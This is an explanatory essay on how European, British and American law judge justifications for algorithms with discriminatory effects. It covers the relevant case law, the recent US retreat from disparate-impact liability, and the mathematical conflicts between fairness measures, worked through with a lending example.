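A British tribunal must decide for itself whether a discriminatory practice is justified, though employers often argue that judges should not second-guess a reasonable business decision. British employment law accepts a version of this argument in unfair dismissal cases, where a tribunal asks whether the dismissal fell within the range of responses open to a reasonable employer. The Court of Appeal refused to extend it to discrimination in *Hardys & Hansons v Lax* (2005). A brewery had refused to let a recruitment manager share her job after maternity leave, and it wanted the tribunal to allow it a margin of discretion. The Court held that the tribunal must take account of the reasonable needs of the business but decide for itself, after a fair and detailed analysis of working practices, whether a full-time post was reasonably necessary.

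The test is stricter than reasonableness because an employer can act reasonably, by the standards of its industry, and still adopt a rule that does more harm than its aim requires. If every lender used the university variable, a test of reasonableness might protect all of them. Under the stricter test, a court looks mainly at the rule and its effects, so a careful approval process does not justify a disproportionate model. Within limits, a careless organisation may even rely on a reason it thought of after adopting the rule.

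The EU court allows member states broad discretion over the aims and methods of social and employment policy, though they may not use it to frustrate the principle of equal treatment. A state that writes a welfare rule may therefore face a lighter review than a bank does. States still need evidence, and an agency such as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which uses a model to look for benefit fraud, has to show that its methods are proportionate.

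### Does accuracy justify the disparity?

Legal scholars disagree about how far a model's accuracy justifies its use. The view attributed to Philipp Hacker in the previous section, that an accurate algorithm will usually pass, follows fairly naturally from the case law. Courts readily accept the aim of predicting who will repay, and an accurate model is a suitable way to achieve it. If every alternative with a smaller disparity is less accurate, none achieves the aim equally well, so the model is necessary. If the court then skips the balance stage, the model passes. On this reasoning, £5,000 a year would be enough to justify keeping the university variable.

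The opposing view relies on courts' statements that they read the test strictly. Tobler stresses that a measure must be more than convenient or desirable. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) show how demanding this could be for a lender. Their example is a credit model that hides a prediction from the loan officer if it is too uncertain, leaving the officer to decide alone. Groups with thin credit records would probably go through this slower and less consistent process more often. The aim is to reduce wrong refusals, but the system is suitable only if officers make fewer mistakes without the prediction, and the evidence for that is doubtful. The lender could also correct the model's probabilities or show the officer the prediction with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that these alternatives put a "substantial evidential burden" on the lender to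 prove that hiding the prediction is necessary and not merely beneficial.

Their example doesn't fully answer Hacker, because it concerns a safeguard that may not improve decisions. The harder case is a model that predicts better than any alternative. Much then depends on how the lender defines its aim. If the aim is to predict default as accurately as possible, no less accurate model can meet it, so the most accurate model always passes the necessity stage. But if the lender only aims to keep losses at a level the business can bear, a model whose borrowers repay 89.6% of the time may serve that aim as well as one whose borrowers repay 90%.

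The second definition fits *Bilka-Kaufhaus* better, since that case requires a real business need, and few lenders could show that they need the last 0.4 percentage points. Hacker's argument is much stronger when the loss of accuracy is large. If the only alternative reduced repayment from 90% to 75%, the lender could plausibly say it would have to stop lending or charge everyone more. The law does not settle the cases between these extremes. Zuiderveen Borgesius concludes that judges have some leeway to decide his bookshop example either way.

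### Decisions about real algorithms

European decisions about algorithms have done little to settle this dispute, but they show how organisations succeed or fail in justifying different treatment. In an early case, a court in Bologna ruled in 2020 against Deliveroo, a food delivery company. Deliveroo ranked its riders partly by whether they turned up for booked shifts, and riders with better rankings could choose their shifts earlier. The algorithm treated riders who were ill or on strike the same as riders who were unreliable. The court held that this was indirect discrimination and awarded damages to the trade unions that had sued. Deliveroo already made exceptions for some absences, such as those caused by a technical fault, so it was hard for the company to argue that the algorithm had to ignore the reasons for all the others.

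The next three decisions come from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings resemble court judgments but are only advisory. Breeze, a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 active users a month, asked the Institute for a ruling on itself in 2023. Its algorithm picks the handful of profiles each user sees a day by predicting which users will like each other. Some users had complained of too little ethnic diversity, and Breeze's own check suggested that the app showed dark-skinned people less often. The algorithm used the text of people's profiles and their record of likes, but had no access to photographs or data about ethnicity.

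The Institute accepted Breeze's account and found indirect discrimination. Breeze had not offered a justification, so the Institute did not examine one. It ruled that Breeze was both allowed and obliged to correct the algorithm, and that doing so would not count as positive discrimination in favour of dark-skinned users. The factual basis was thin. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) point out in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* that a statistical analysis would be needed to establish that the app put dark-skinned users at a disadvantage.

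De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius also sketch the defence that Breeze could have tried, which they think might have succeeded. Finding people a suitable date is plausibly a legitimate aim, even though Breeze earns money from each date. The algorithm would be suitable if it produced more matches than random suggestions. Necessity would be the most contentious stage, and Breeze would have to show that it had investigated other methods as thoroughly as it could.

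Breeze is a good test of the argument from accuracy, because its algorithm may have discriminated by predicting correctly. Dutch law leaves people free to prefer dates of a particular ethnicity. If many light-skinned users prefer light-skinned dates, an algorithm that predicts their likes perfectly will show them dark-skinned users less often. But algorithms of this type also tend to recommend popular people more than their popularity warrants. Breeze could reduce the part of the disparity this causes without making its predictions worse, so accuracy would not justify that part.

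A month later, the Institute ruled in the case of the student who said that exam software had failed to recognise her face because of her dark skin. Her university, the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, proved that the software had not disadvantaged her more than light-skinned students. This rebutted the presumption of discrimination, so the university did not need a justification. The Institute did criticise how the university had handled her complaint.

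Meta, the owner of Facebook, could not rebut the presumption against it. Global Witness, a campaign group, had placed advertisements for real jobs on Facebook in Britain, the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa, according to HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across the countries tested, men made up 90.9% of those shown advertisements for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% of those shown advertisements for jobs such as preschool teacher. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took this evidence to the Institute.

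Meta's public defence, which a spokesperson gave to CNN in 2023, was that it did not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). This does not answer the complaint, because Facebook's own algorithm decides who sees an advertisement after the advertiser has placed it. The algorithm learns from what people click on, so it can pick up and reinforce stereotypes without any instruction from an advertiser. According to MediaLaws, Meta acknowledged that data about gender could be part of the algorithm and did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping.

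On 18 February 2025, the Institute found that Meta had discriminated indirectly by gender. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, explains that the Institute held that Meta's duty of care required it to monitor how far its algorithm produced stereotyped results and take measures to neutralise them. Meta had not shown that it did either. Classifying the discrimination as indirect was fairly generous to Meta. If the algorithm uses a person's gender to decide which jobs she sees, this is arguably direct discrimination, which Meta could not have defended with a general justification.

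Meta would also have had difficulty showing necessity. CNN (2025) reported that the company had changed its algorithm for housing, employment and credit advertisements in the United States after lawsuits there about such advertisements. It would be hard to argue that nothing similar was possible in the Netherlands.

The French Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that it found Facebook's system treated users differently because of their gender, which it considered indirect discrimination. The watchdog recommended that Meta make its job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report on its measures, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Like the Dutch rulings, the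 recommendation does not bind Meta as a court order would. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options.

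## The American test and its narrowing since 2025

American law requires claimants to prove more than European law does. It is also changing quickly, because the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rules on disparate impact.

### Griggs and the three steps

The American test comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The company had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced the test on the day Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, took effect. The trial court still found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because a requirement that disproportionately excludes one group has to be related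 to the job.

In 1989 the Court weakened this rule in *Wards Cove*, a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery. An employer now only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the claimant had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed that part of the decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is hostile to the doctrine, sets out the resulting steps:

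1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows business necessity, meaning that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

The requirement to identify a particular practice could defeat many claims about AI, because the input that caused the disparity may be unknown. The 1991 Act partly addresses this by allowing a court to treat the whole decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

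The main difference from Europe is who has to prove whether a milder rule would work. A European lender must show that its rule is necessary, so it can lose because it never looked for a milder one, whereas an American claimant has to find the milder rule herself. In our lending example, she would have to find out that the model works almost as well without the university variable, probably after a court had ordered the lender to hand over its model and data. A later section covers how to search for such alternatives.

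The American test also has no separate balancing stage. If an employer shows business necessity and the claimant fails to prove an alternative, the employer wins however much harm the practice does. A British court could still hold that the harm outweighs the benefit.

### The four-fifths rule

Title VII does not define how large a disparity has to be to count as disparate impact. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under their four-fifths rule, the agencies divide each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group, and generally treat a result below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact.

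The guidelines cover employment, but we can borrow the calculation for our lender, which approves 60% of group B and 80% of group A:

60 / 80 = 0.75

This is below 0.8, so the rule flags the model. The lender would need to approve 640 people in group B to reach 0.8, which is the number it approves without the university variable.

The rule is a screening device, not the legal standard, partly because a ratio does not reflect the number of people involved. The last column below divides the gap in approval rates by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance. Courts often treat a gap of more than two or three standard errors as a sign that chance does not explain it.

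| Applicants in each group | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 9.8 |
| 100,000 | 80% | 78% | 0.975 | 11.0 |

The rule flags the lender with ten applicants in each group, where the gap is two people. It passes the largest lender, whose gap is almost certainly not due to chance, though a court might think two percentage points too small to matter. The result can also depend on whether we compare approval rates or refusal rates. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, which easily passes, but the lender refuses the second group five times as often.

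A low ratio also helps only with the first step of the legal test, because it cannot show whether the employer had a good reason. The rule's official status now looks precarious. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that in October 2026 the EEOC asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the agency's decades-old hiring guidelines.

### The constitutional objection

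The American Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race. Critics of disparate-impact liability argue that such liability makes the government do so indirectly. They reason that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, so nearly every employer is exposed to a claim. In their view, an employer's safest protection is to select applicants from each group at equal rates, which means making decisions by race. They conclude that the government may not push employers into discrimination it may not practice itself.

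The premise that nearly everything has a disparate impact is fairly well supported. The law professor Gail Heriot promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could show her a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group. When she wrote about the offer in 2020, she had not had to pay.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose after New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters. White candidates had done better than others, and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was intentional discrimination under Title VII, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose such a claim. The Court did not decide whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional. Justice Scalia wrote separately that the liability puts "a racial thumb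 on the scales" and that the Court would eventually have to decide that question. He suggested that the doctrine might survive as a way of detecting hidden intent.

In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that liability based on a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions. It required claimants to show that a specific policy had caused the disparity, and it allowed defendants to explain their reasons for the policy.

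President Trump took up the objection in Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing such liability.

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, turned the objection into a new reading of Title VII on 9 June 2026. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and that disparate impact should count only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. It made three corrections:

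- An employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumptively job-related.
- The claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and must give plausible grounds for this from the start of the case.
- The claimant must prove that an alternative would be equally effective, taking cost into account.

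The reasoning behind the last correction is that an employer who rejects a fairer method that costs nothing extra may well want the disparity, whereas one who rejects a more expensive method could simply be avoiding the expense. On this reading, our lender would win easily if Title VII covered loans, because the university variable helps to predict default and dropping it costs £5,000 a year.

The Office also considers it intentional discrimination to adopt a neutral rule in order to change the racial balance. This makes AI systems harder to audit, because a lender can safely drop a variable that predicts badly, but dropping the same variable to approve more applicants from group B may count as intentional discrimination.

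The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, followed on 7 August 2026 with the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. The agency endorsed the constitutional objection, added that Congress had never given it the power to bring such claims, and called the four-fifths rule a "suspect" method.

### The defenders' reply

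On 1 July 2026 a group of former EEOC leaders called the Office's opinion "legally flawed" and warned that it could mislead employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. Their arguments begin with the text and history of Title VII, where the opinion looks vulnerable. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991 and required employers to demonstrate "business necessity", which suggests a stricter standard than convenience.

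The opinion's treatment of alternatives has a similar problem. When the Office quotes the statute, it inserts the words "equally effective" in square brackets, though Congress did not use them. It takes the phrase, and the point about cost, from *Wards Cove*. But the 1991 Act requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. The Office can answer that the passage on cost in *Wards Cove* quoted a 1988 opinion, though only four of the nine justices had joined that part of the 1988 opinion.

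Defenders can also say that employers can protect themselves without considering race by checking that their requirements predict performance. New Haven could have done this, and it would probably have won the lawsuit it feared, because the Supreme Court found that its exam was job-related. The Office instead concludes that fear of liability pushed the city into discriminating even though it was not liable. It adds that checking is expensive. For one common type of study, the EEOC guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation.

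The last argument for the doctrine is that intent is hard to prove, especially with software. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, made this point about machine learning in 2020. The FTC replies that judges have decades of experience in detecting false excuses. That experience is less useful when a model has learned a pattern that nobody chose, because there may be no false excuse to detect.

The constitutional objection is persuasive against an organisation that adjusts its results to fit a racial target, but much less so against one that tests its model and removes a variable that adds nothing. The Supreme Court tried to separate these cases with its 2015 safeguards, and the Office has gone further than the Court did. The Office may still have predicted the Court's direction correctly. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court limited liability under part of the Voting Rights Act to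 cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination, although Congress had written that provision in terms of results.

### What each act changed

| Date | Act | What it changed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | Executive Order 14281 | Agencies must give disparate-impact enforcement low priority | Every statute |
| 10 December 2025 | Justice Department rule | Removed disparate impact from its regulations for bodies that receive federal money | The ban on intentional discrimination |
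| 22 April 2026 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule | Its credit regulation no longer recognises disparate-impact claims | The ban on intentional discrimination in lending |
| 9 June 2026 | Office of Legal Counsel opinion on Title VII | Gave the EEOC a narrower reading of the law | The statute, court precedents and private claims |
| 12 June 2026 | Office of Legal Counsel opinion on credit | Concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination | The courts' power to disagree |
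| 7 August 2026 | FTC policy statement | Ended the agency's disparate-impact claims, and all its discrimination claims under its general consumer protection power | Its claims of intentional discrimination in lending |

The FTC also loosened three earlier settlements, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. In October 2022, in a case against a car dealer, a majority of commissioners first supported using the agency's general consumer protection power against discrimination. No court ever ruled on that use.

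The EEOC has since also rescinded its guidelines on affirmative action and announced that it had voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records. On 8 December 2026, it voted 2–1 to end a 1966 rule that required companies to report their workers' race and sex (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The EEOC had used these figures for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. The vote does not change the legal test, but it removes a source of evidence for the test's first step.

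Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII because the June opinion does not have the force of law. Private claims and claims under state law survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The FTC also disclaims any effect on state law.

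An American version of our lender therefore faces little risk from federal agencies over the university variable, but applicants and states could still challenge it. A rejected applicant could sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and ask the court to reject the agencies' reading, since some courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under that Act. If the loans were mortgages, she could also sue under the Fair Housing Act. States can act on their own, as Massachusetts did when it settled with Earnest in July 2025, less than three months after the executive order.

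### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known private case about AI is against Workday, a company that sells recruitment software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, but in 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case continue on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

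Workday then argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. At a hearing in June 2026, the judge called this argument "odd" and said it would seem to subject the California-based company to the laws of all fifty states and of countries around the world (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). Later that month she refused to dismiss the contested claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The case continues with claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

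A refusal to dismiss means only that the allegations could amount to a violation if they are true. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, or decided whether business necessity would justify them.

The federal retreat affects this case less than one might expect, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age claims out of its opinion. It did so because age classifications receive less constitutional scrutiny than racial ones. Age claims do have their own test, which is easier for employers to meet. The employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the claimant cannot win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative existed. If Workday's tools penalise long gaps since graduation, for example, the dispute would be about whether that is reasonable, even if a less discriminatory tool would work as well.

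### The middle-school admissions case

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026). The case concerns four selective middle-school programmes in Maryland. By 2013–14 Asian American pupils filled nearly half the places. After consultants criticised the racial disparities in 2016, the school district changed its criteria and later introduced a lottery. The test score needed to enter the lottery depends on the poverty level of the pupil's current school. According to the association's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), pupils from the schools with the least poverty had to reach the district's 93rd percentile in maths, and those from the schools with the most poverty only the 60th.

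The association, a group of parents, says the district adopted these rules to admit fewer Asian Americans. The district calls its policy a "colorblind lottery", according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because Asian Americans' share of places had not fallen below their share of applicants. At one school, their share of invitations dropped from 45.6% to 31.5% under an earlier version of the new criteria. Under the appeals court's rule, that drop would not have counted as disparate impact if Asian Americans had made up 30% of applicants.

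The parents asked the Supreme Court whether they had to show any disparate impact before a court could consider evidence of intent. The Court chose a narrower question and will decide whether people who challenge a neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory must show that their group as a whole did badly compared with its share of the applicants.

The Court will not decide whether the district discriminated, and a win for the parents would only revive their lawsuit. It also has not agreed to decide whether disparate-impact liability under Title VII is constitutional or what business necessity means. The parents allege intentional discrimination by a public body, so disparate impact is a requirement they want removed, not the basis of their claim. Law360's *Employment Authority* suggests that the case may still affect employment law, which is plausible if the Court comments on neutral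 policies designed to change a racial balance. The parents' brief was due on 10 December 2026 and the district's is due on 19 January 2027.

The answer could matter to a public body that adjusts an AI system to narrow a gap. Suppose a public lender can make 1,400 loans and changes its model so that group A receives 760 of them instead of 800. Group A makes up half the applicants and still gets 54% of the loans. Under the appeals court's rule, a rejected applicant from group A could not begin a claim of intentional discrimination. If the parents win, she could, but she would still have to prove that the lender made the change because of race.

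## Measuring the disparity when fairness measures conflict

Every legal test described so far starts from a disparity, but one model can produce several disparities that favour different groups. Our lender approves a smaller share of group B, yet its refusals are more often wrong in group A. Anyone who offers or challenges a justification has to choose which disparity to measure, and that choice can decide whether the justification succeeds.

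### One table, several measures

To approve an applicant is to predict that the applicant will repay, so we can sort the lender's results by prediction and outcome.

| | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Group A, refused | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Group B, approved | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Group B, refused | 60 | 340 | 400 |

*Equal selection rates*, also called statistical or demographic parity, means approving the same share of each group. The lender fails this measure because it approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B. The four-fifths rule is a loose version of the measure. The calculation doesn't include repayment, so even a lender with perfect foresight would fail when base rates differ. To approve 700 people in each group, that lender would have to refuse 100 people in group A who would repay and lend to 100 people in group B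 who would default.

*Predictive parity* means that a prediction is right equally often in each group. The share of approvals that are right, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is 90% in both groups (720 of 800 in group A and 540 of 600 in group B). Refusals are right 60% of the time in group A (120 of 200) and 85% in group B (340 of 400). The lender therefore passes under *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which compares only positive predictions, but fails under *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026), which compares both kinds.

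*Error-rate balance* instead compares applicants with the same outcome. The false negative rate (FNR), the share of good payers whom the lender refuses, is 10% in both groups (80 of 800 and 60 of 600). The false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-payers whom the lender approves, is 40% in group A (80 of 200) and 15% in group B (60 of 400), so the lender fails this measure.

*Calibration* applies to scores rather than decisions. If the model gives applicants a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% of them should repay in each group. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose another lender, with calibrated scores, approves everyone who scores at least 75%. In group A it approves 400 people who score 95% and 400 who score 75%. In group B it approves 100 who score 95% and 400 who score 75%. In group A 85% of approved applicants repay, compared with 79% in group B, because a larger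 share of those approved in group A score 95%.

Benger and Ligett found a procedure that restores predictive parity for both approvals and refusals with the smallest loss of accuracy. It requires knowing each applicant's group and may involve deciding some cases at random. It can also widen the gap in approval rates. One of their equations implies that, under full predictive parity, this gap equals the difference in base rates divided by the difference between the share of approved applicants who repay and the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. If these shares were 90% and 15% in both groups, the gap would be 0.20 / 0.75, or about 27 percentage points instead of 20.

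A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can therefore calculate selection rates and the accuracy of its approvals, but it has to estimate the error rates.

### Why unequal base rates force a gap

The lender's false positive rates differ between groups even though its approvals are equally accurate and it refuses the same share of good payers in each. Chouldechova proved that this has to happen when base rates differ.

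Take a group of n applicants with base rate p, so that pn of them would repay. The lender approves all of these except the share it wrongly refuses:

good payers approved = pn × (1 − FNR)

If 90% of approvals are right, the lender approves one non-payer for every nine good payers. In general it approves (1 − PPV)/PPV non-payers for each good payer:

non-payers approved = pn × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

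The group contains (1 − p)n non-payers. Dividing by that number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the lender, this gives:

Group A: 0.8/0.2 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 0.40

Group B: 0.6/0.4 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 0.15

PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, so the whole gap comes from p/(1 − p), the ratio of good payers to non-payers, which is 4 in group A and 1.5 in group B. The lender makes more bad approvals in group A because it makes more approvals there. Group A also has fewer non-payers, so a larger share of them is approved.

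Chouldechova describes three ways to live with this result. The table applies them to the lender.

| What the lender equalises | What it gives up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of approvals and FNR | Equal FPR | The current model, with 40% against 15% |
| Accuracy of approvals and FPR | Equal FNR | It approves only 300 people in group A and refuses 66% of that group's good payers, against 10% in group B |
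| FNR and FPR | Equal accuracy of approvals | It approves 100 more non-payers in group B, where only 77% of approvals are then right |

The last option would cost the lender £200,000 a year if each default costs £2,000, as assumed earlier, and leave 100 more people in default. Chouldechova nevertheless thinks giving up predictive parity may be the best choice in some criminal cases, and notes that a court could do so by setting a different cutoff for each group. Under EU and British law, however, setting separate cutoffs by ethnic origin would generally be direct discrimination, so some mathematically possible options are not legally available.

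### COMPAS and the general theorem

Chouldechova was trying to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants by their risk of reoffending. Courts have used the scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida. It reported that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have received a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was right about equally often for both groups.

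Both sides described the data correctly. In the 6,150 cases that Chouldechova analysed, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. With those base rates and equally accurate labels, the error rates had to differ. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for White defendants, without making the labels less accurate, would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend.

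A positive prediction is bad for the defendant in this case, but in our example it means getting a loan. A high false positive rate therefore means that many innocent defendants are harmed, but in our example it means that many people who will default get loans. Anyone who reports these rates should state which prediction counts as positive.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

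- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the predicted outcome receive the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have it also receive the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. We can see why from the lender's base rates. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate. Let x be the average score of good payers and y the average score of non-payers, and suppose both are the same in each group. Then:

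0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8

0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.2x − 0.2y = 0.2, so x − y = 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every good payer must score 1 and every non-payer 0. If the base rates were equal, the two lines would be identical and this conclusion would not follow. The lender could then satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, though that would not help it choose borrowers.

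The theorem applies however someone produces the scores. A lender cannot escape it by replacing its model with loan officers.

### What the theorems excuse

When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, nobody can fairly blame an organisation for failing to satisfy all these measures at once. This is a good answer to a critic who treats one unequal measure as proof of discrimination, but not to one who says the organisation chose the wrong measure. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly make no recommendation about how to handle the conflict.

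The theorems also do not excuse every gap, however large. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) calculates a minimum for the sum of the gap in selection rates and the larger of the two gaps in error rates. The minimum is the difference in base rates multiplied by how well the model separates the two outcomes, measured as the share of good payers approved minus the share of non-payers approved. In group B this separation is 90% − 15% = 75 percentage points, so the minimum is 0.20 × 75 = 15 points. The lender's actual sum is 20 + 25 = 45 points.

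The lender would reach the minimum if its error rates in group A matched those in group B. It would then approve 750 people in group A instead of 800, and the approval gap would fall from 20 points to 15. Differing base rates explain those 15 points, and the lender's greater leniency towards non-payers in group A explains the other five. The lender may be unable to match the error rates with the data it has, since repayment seems harder to predict in group A. But it should have to show that rather than just cite an impossibility theorem. Smola and Smola also tested several methods for building fair models on three datasets, and most of the results fell well short of the best trade-off the theorem allows.

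The theorems also cannot establish that anyone measured the base rates fairly. In the earlier example, the lender's staff reported late payers as defaulters only in group B. If 30 of the 60 recorded defaulters in group B had only paid late, 95% of approvals in that group would be right, compared with 90% in group A. The lender would have held group B to a stricter standard, even though the recorded data showed predictive parity. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that errors in recorded outcomes can make measured error rates higher or lower than the true ones, so an auditor cannot assume that the errors cancel out.

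COMPAS has the same weakness. Its developers wanted to predict crime, but researchers can only observe recorded crime. Chouldechova cites official figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders in one group more often, comparing the groups' error rates may be misleading.

### Getting close on several measures

Organisations seldom need exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small gaps between groups in FPR, FNR and PPV and counted the mathematically possible combinations of values. With a tolerance of five percentage points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. They note that differences of 10 to 15 points are common.

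Our lender is on the edge of this range. It could bring all three gaps within five points if it approved only 38 non-payers in group A instead of 80, while still approving 720 good payers. Good payers would then make up 95% of its approvals in group A and 90% in group B, and its false positive rates would be 19% and 15%. These figures are consistent with each other, but the lender would still have to build a model that predicts this well.

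Bell and colleagues also ran tests on five real datasets. In data on 30,000 Taiwanese bank customers, the recorded default rate was 24% for men and 21% for women, and they could satisfy their constraints at every list length they tried. In results from a Ukrainian school examination in German, the rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils, and no list satisfied the constraints.

These tests are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers searched for a suitable list of people using a program that already knew the outcomes. They reason that if such a list exists, some model could select it. That is true in principle, but a lender has to choose its borrowers before it knows who will repay. The tests are more useful as a warning, because if the program can't find a suitable list even when it knows the outcomes, no real model will.

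Kleinberg and colleagues proved that nearly satisfying their conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. This is compatible with the findings of Bell and colleagues, but the conditions can be demanding even with a modest tolerance. For example, if we allow the average scores in our equations to differ by five points between groups, good payers in group B must still score at least 75 points higher on average than non-payers.

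Other researchers change the fairness conditions or the assumptions instead of the tolerance. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, replace calibration with a weaker condition that is compatible with error-rate balance. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. People may respond to a rule, for example by paying off debts because they know the lender checks them. In the paper's mathematical model, some rules can then achieve both predictive parity and error-rate balance. Chouldechova's identity implies that an imperfect rule can do this only by bringing the base rates together. A lender that relied on this argument would need evidence that its applicants respond in that way.

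Adding more measures to a checklist doesn't solve the problem either. Smola and Smola proved that if the data for two groups differ at all, a model can pass every measure on any finite list and still fail another. But they count any statistical difference between the groups as potential unfairness, including differences nobody would object to, so failing a measure isn't always a cause for concern. We still need a moral or legal argument to decide which differences matter.

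### Are unequal error rates unfair?

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that predictive parity and error rates measure different things. When predictive parity holds, a decision-maker can judge how far to believe a prediction without knowing the person's group. Fairness usually concerns how we treat people, so Hellman considers predictive parity a poor measure of it. If an exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's, we cannot tell whether it is unfair to men until we know whether their marks are too high or too low.

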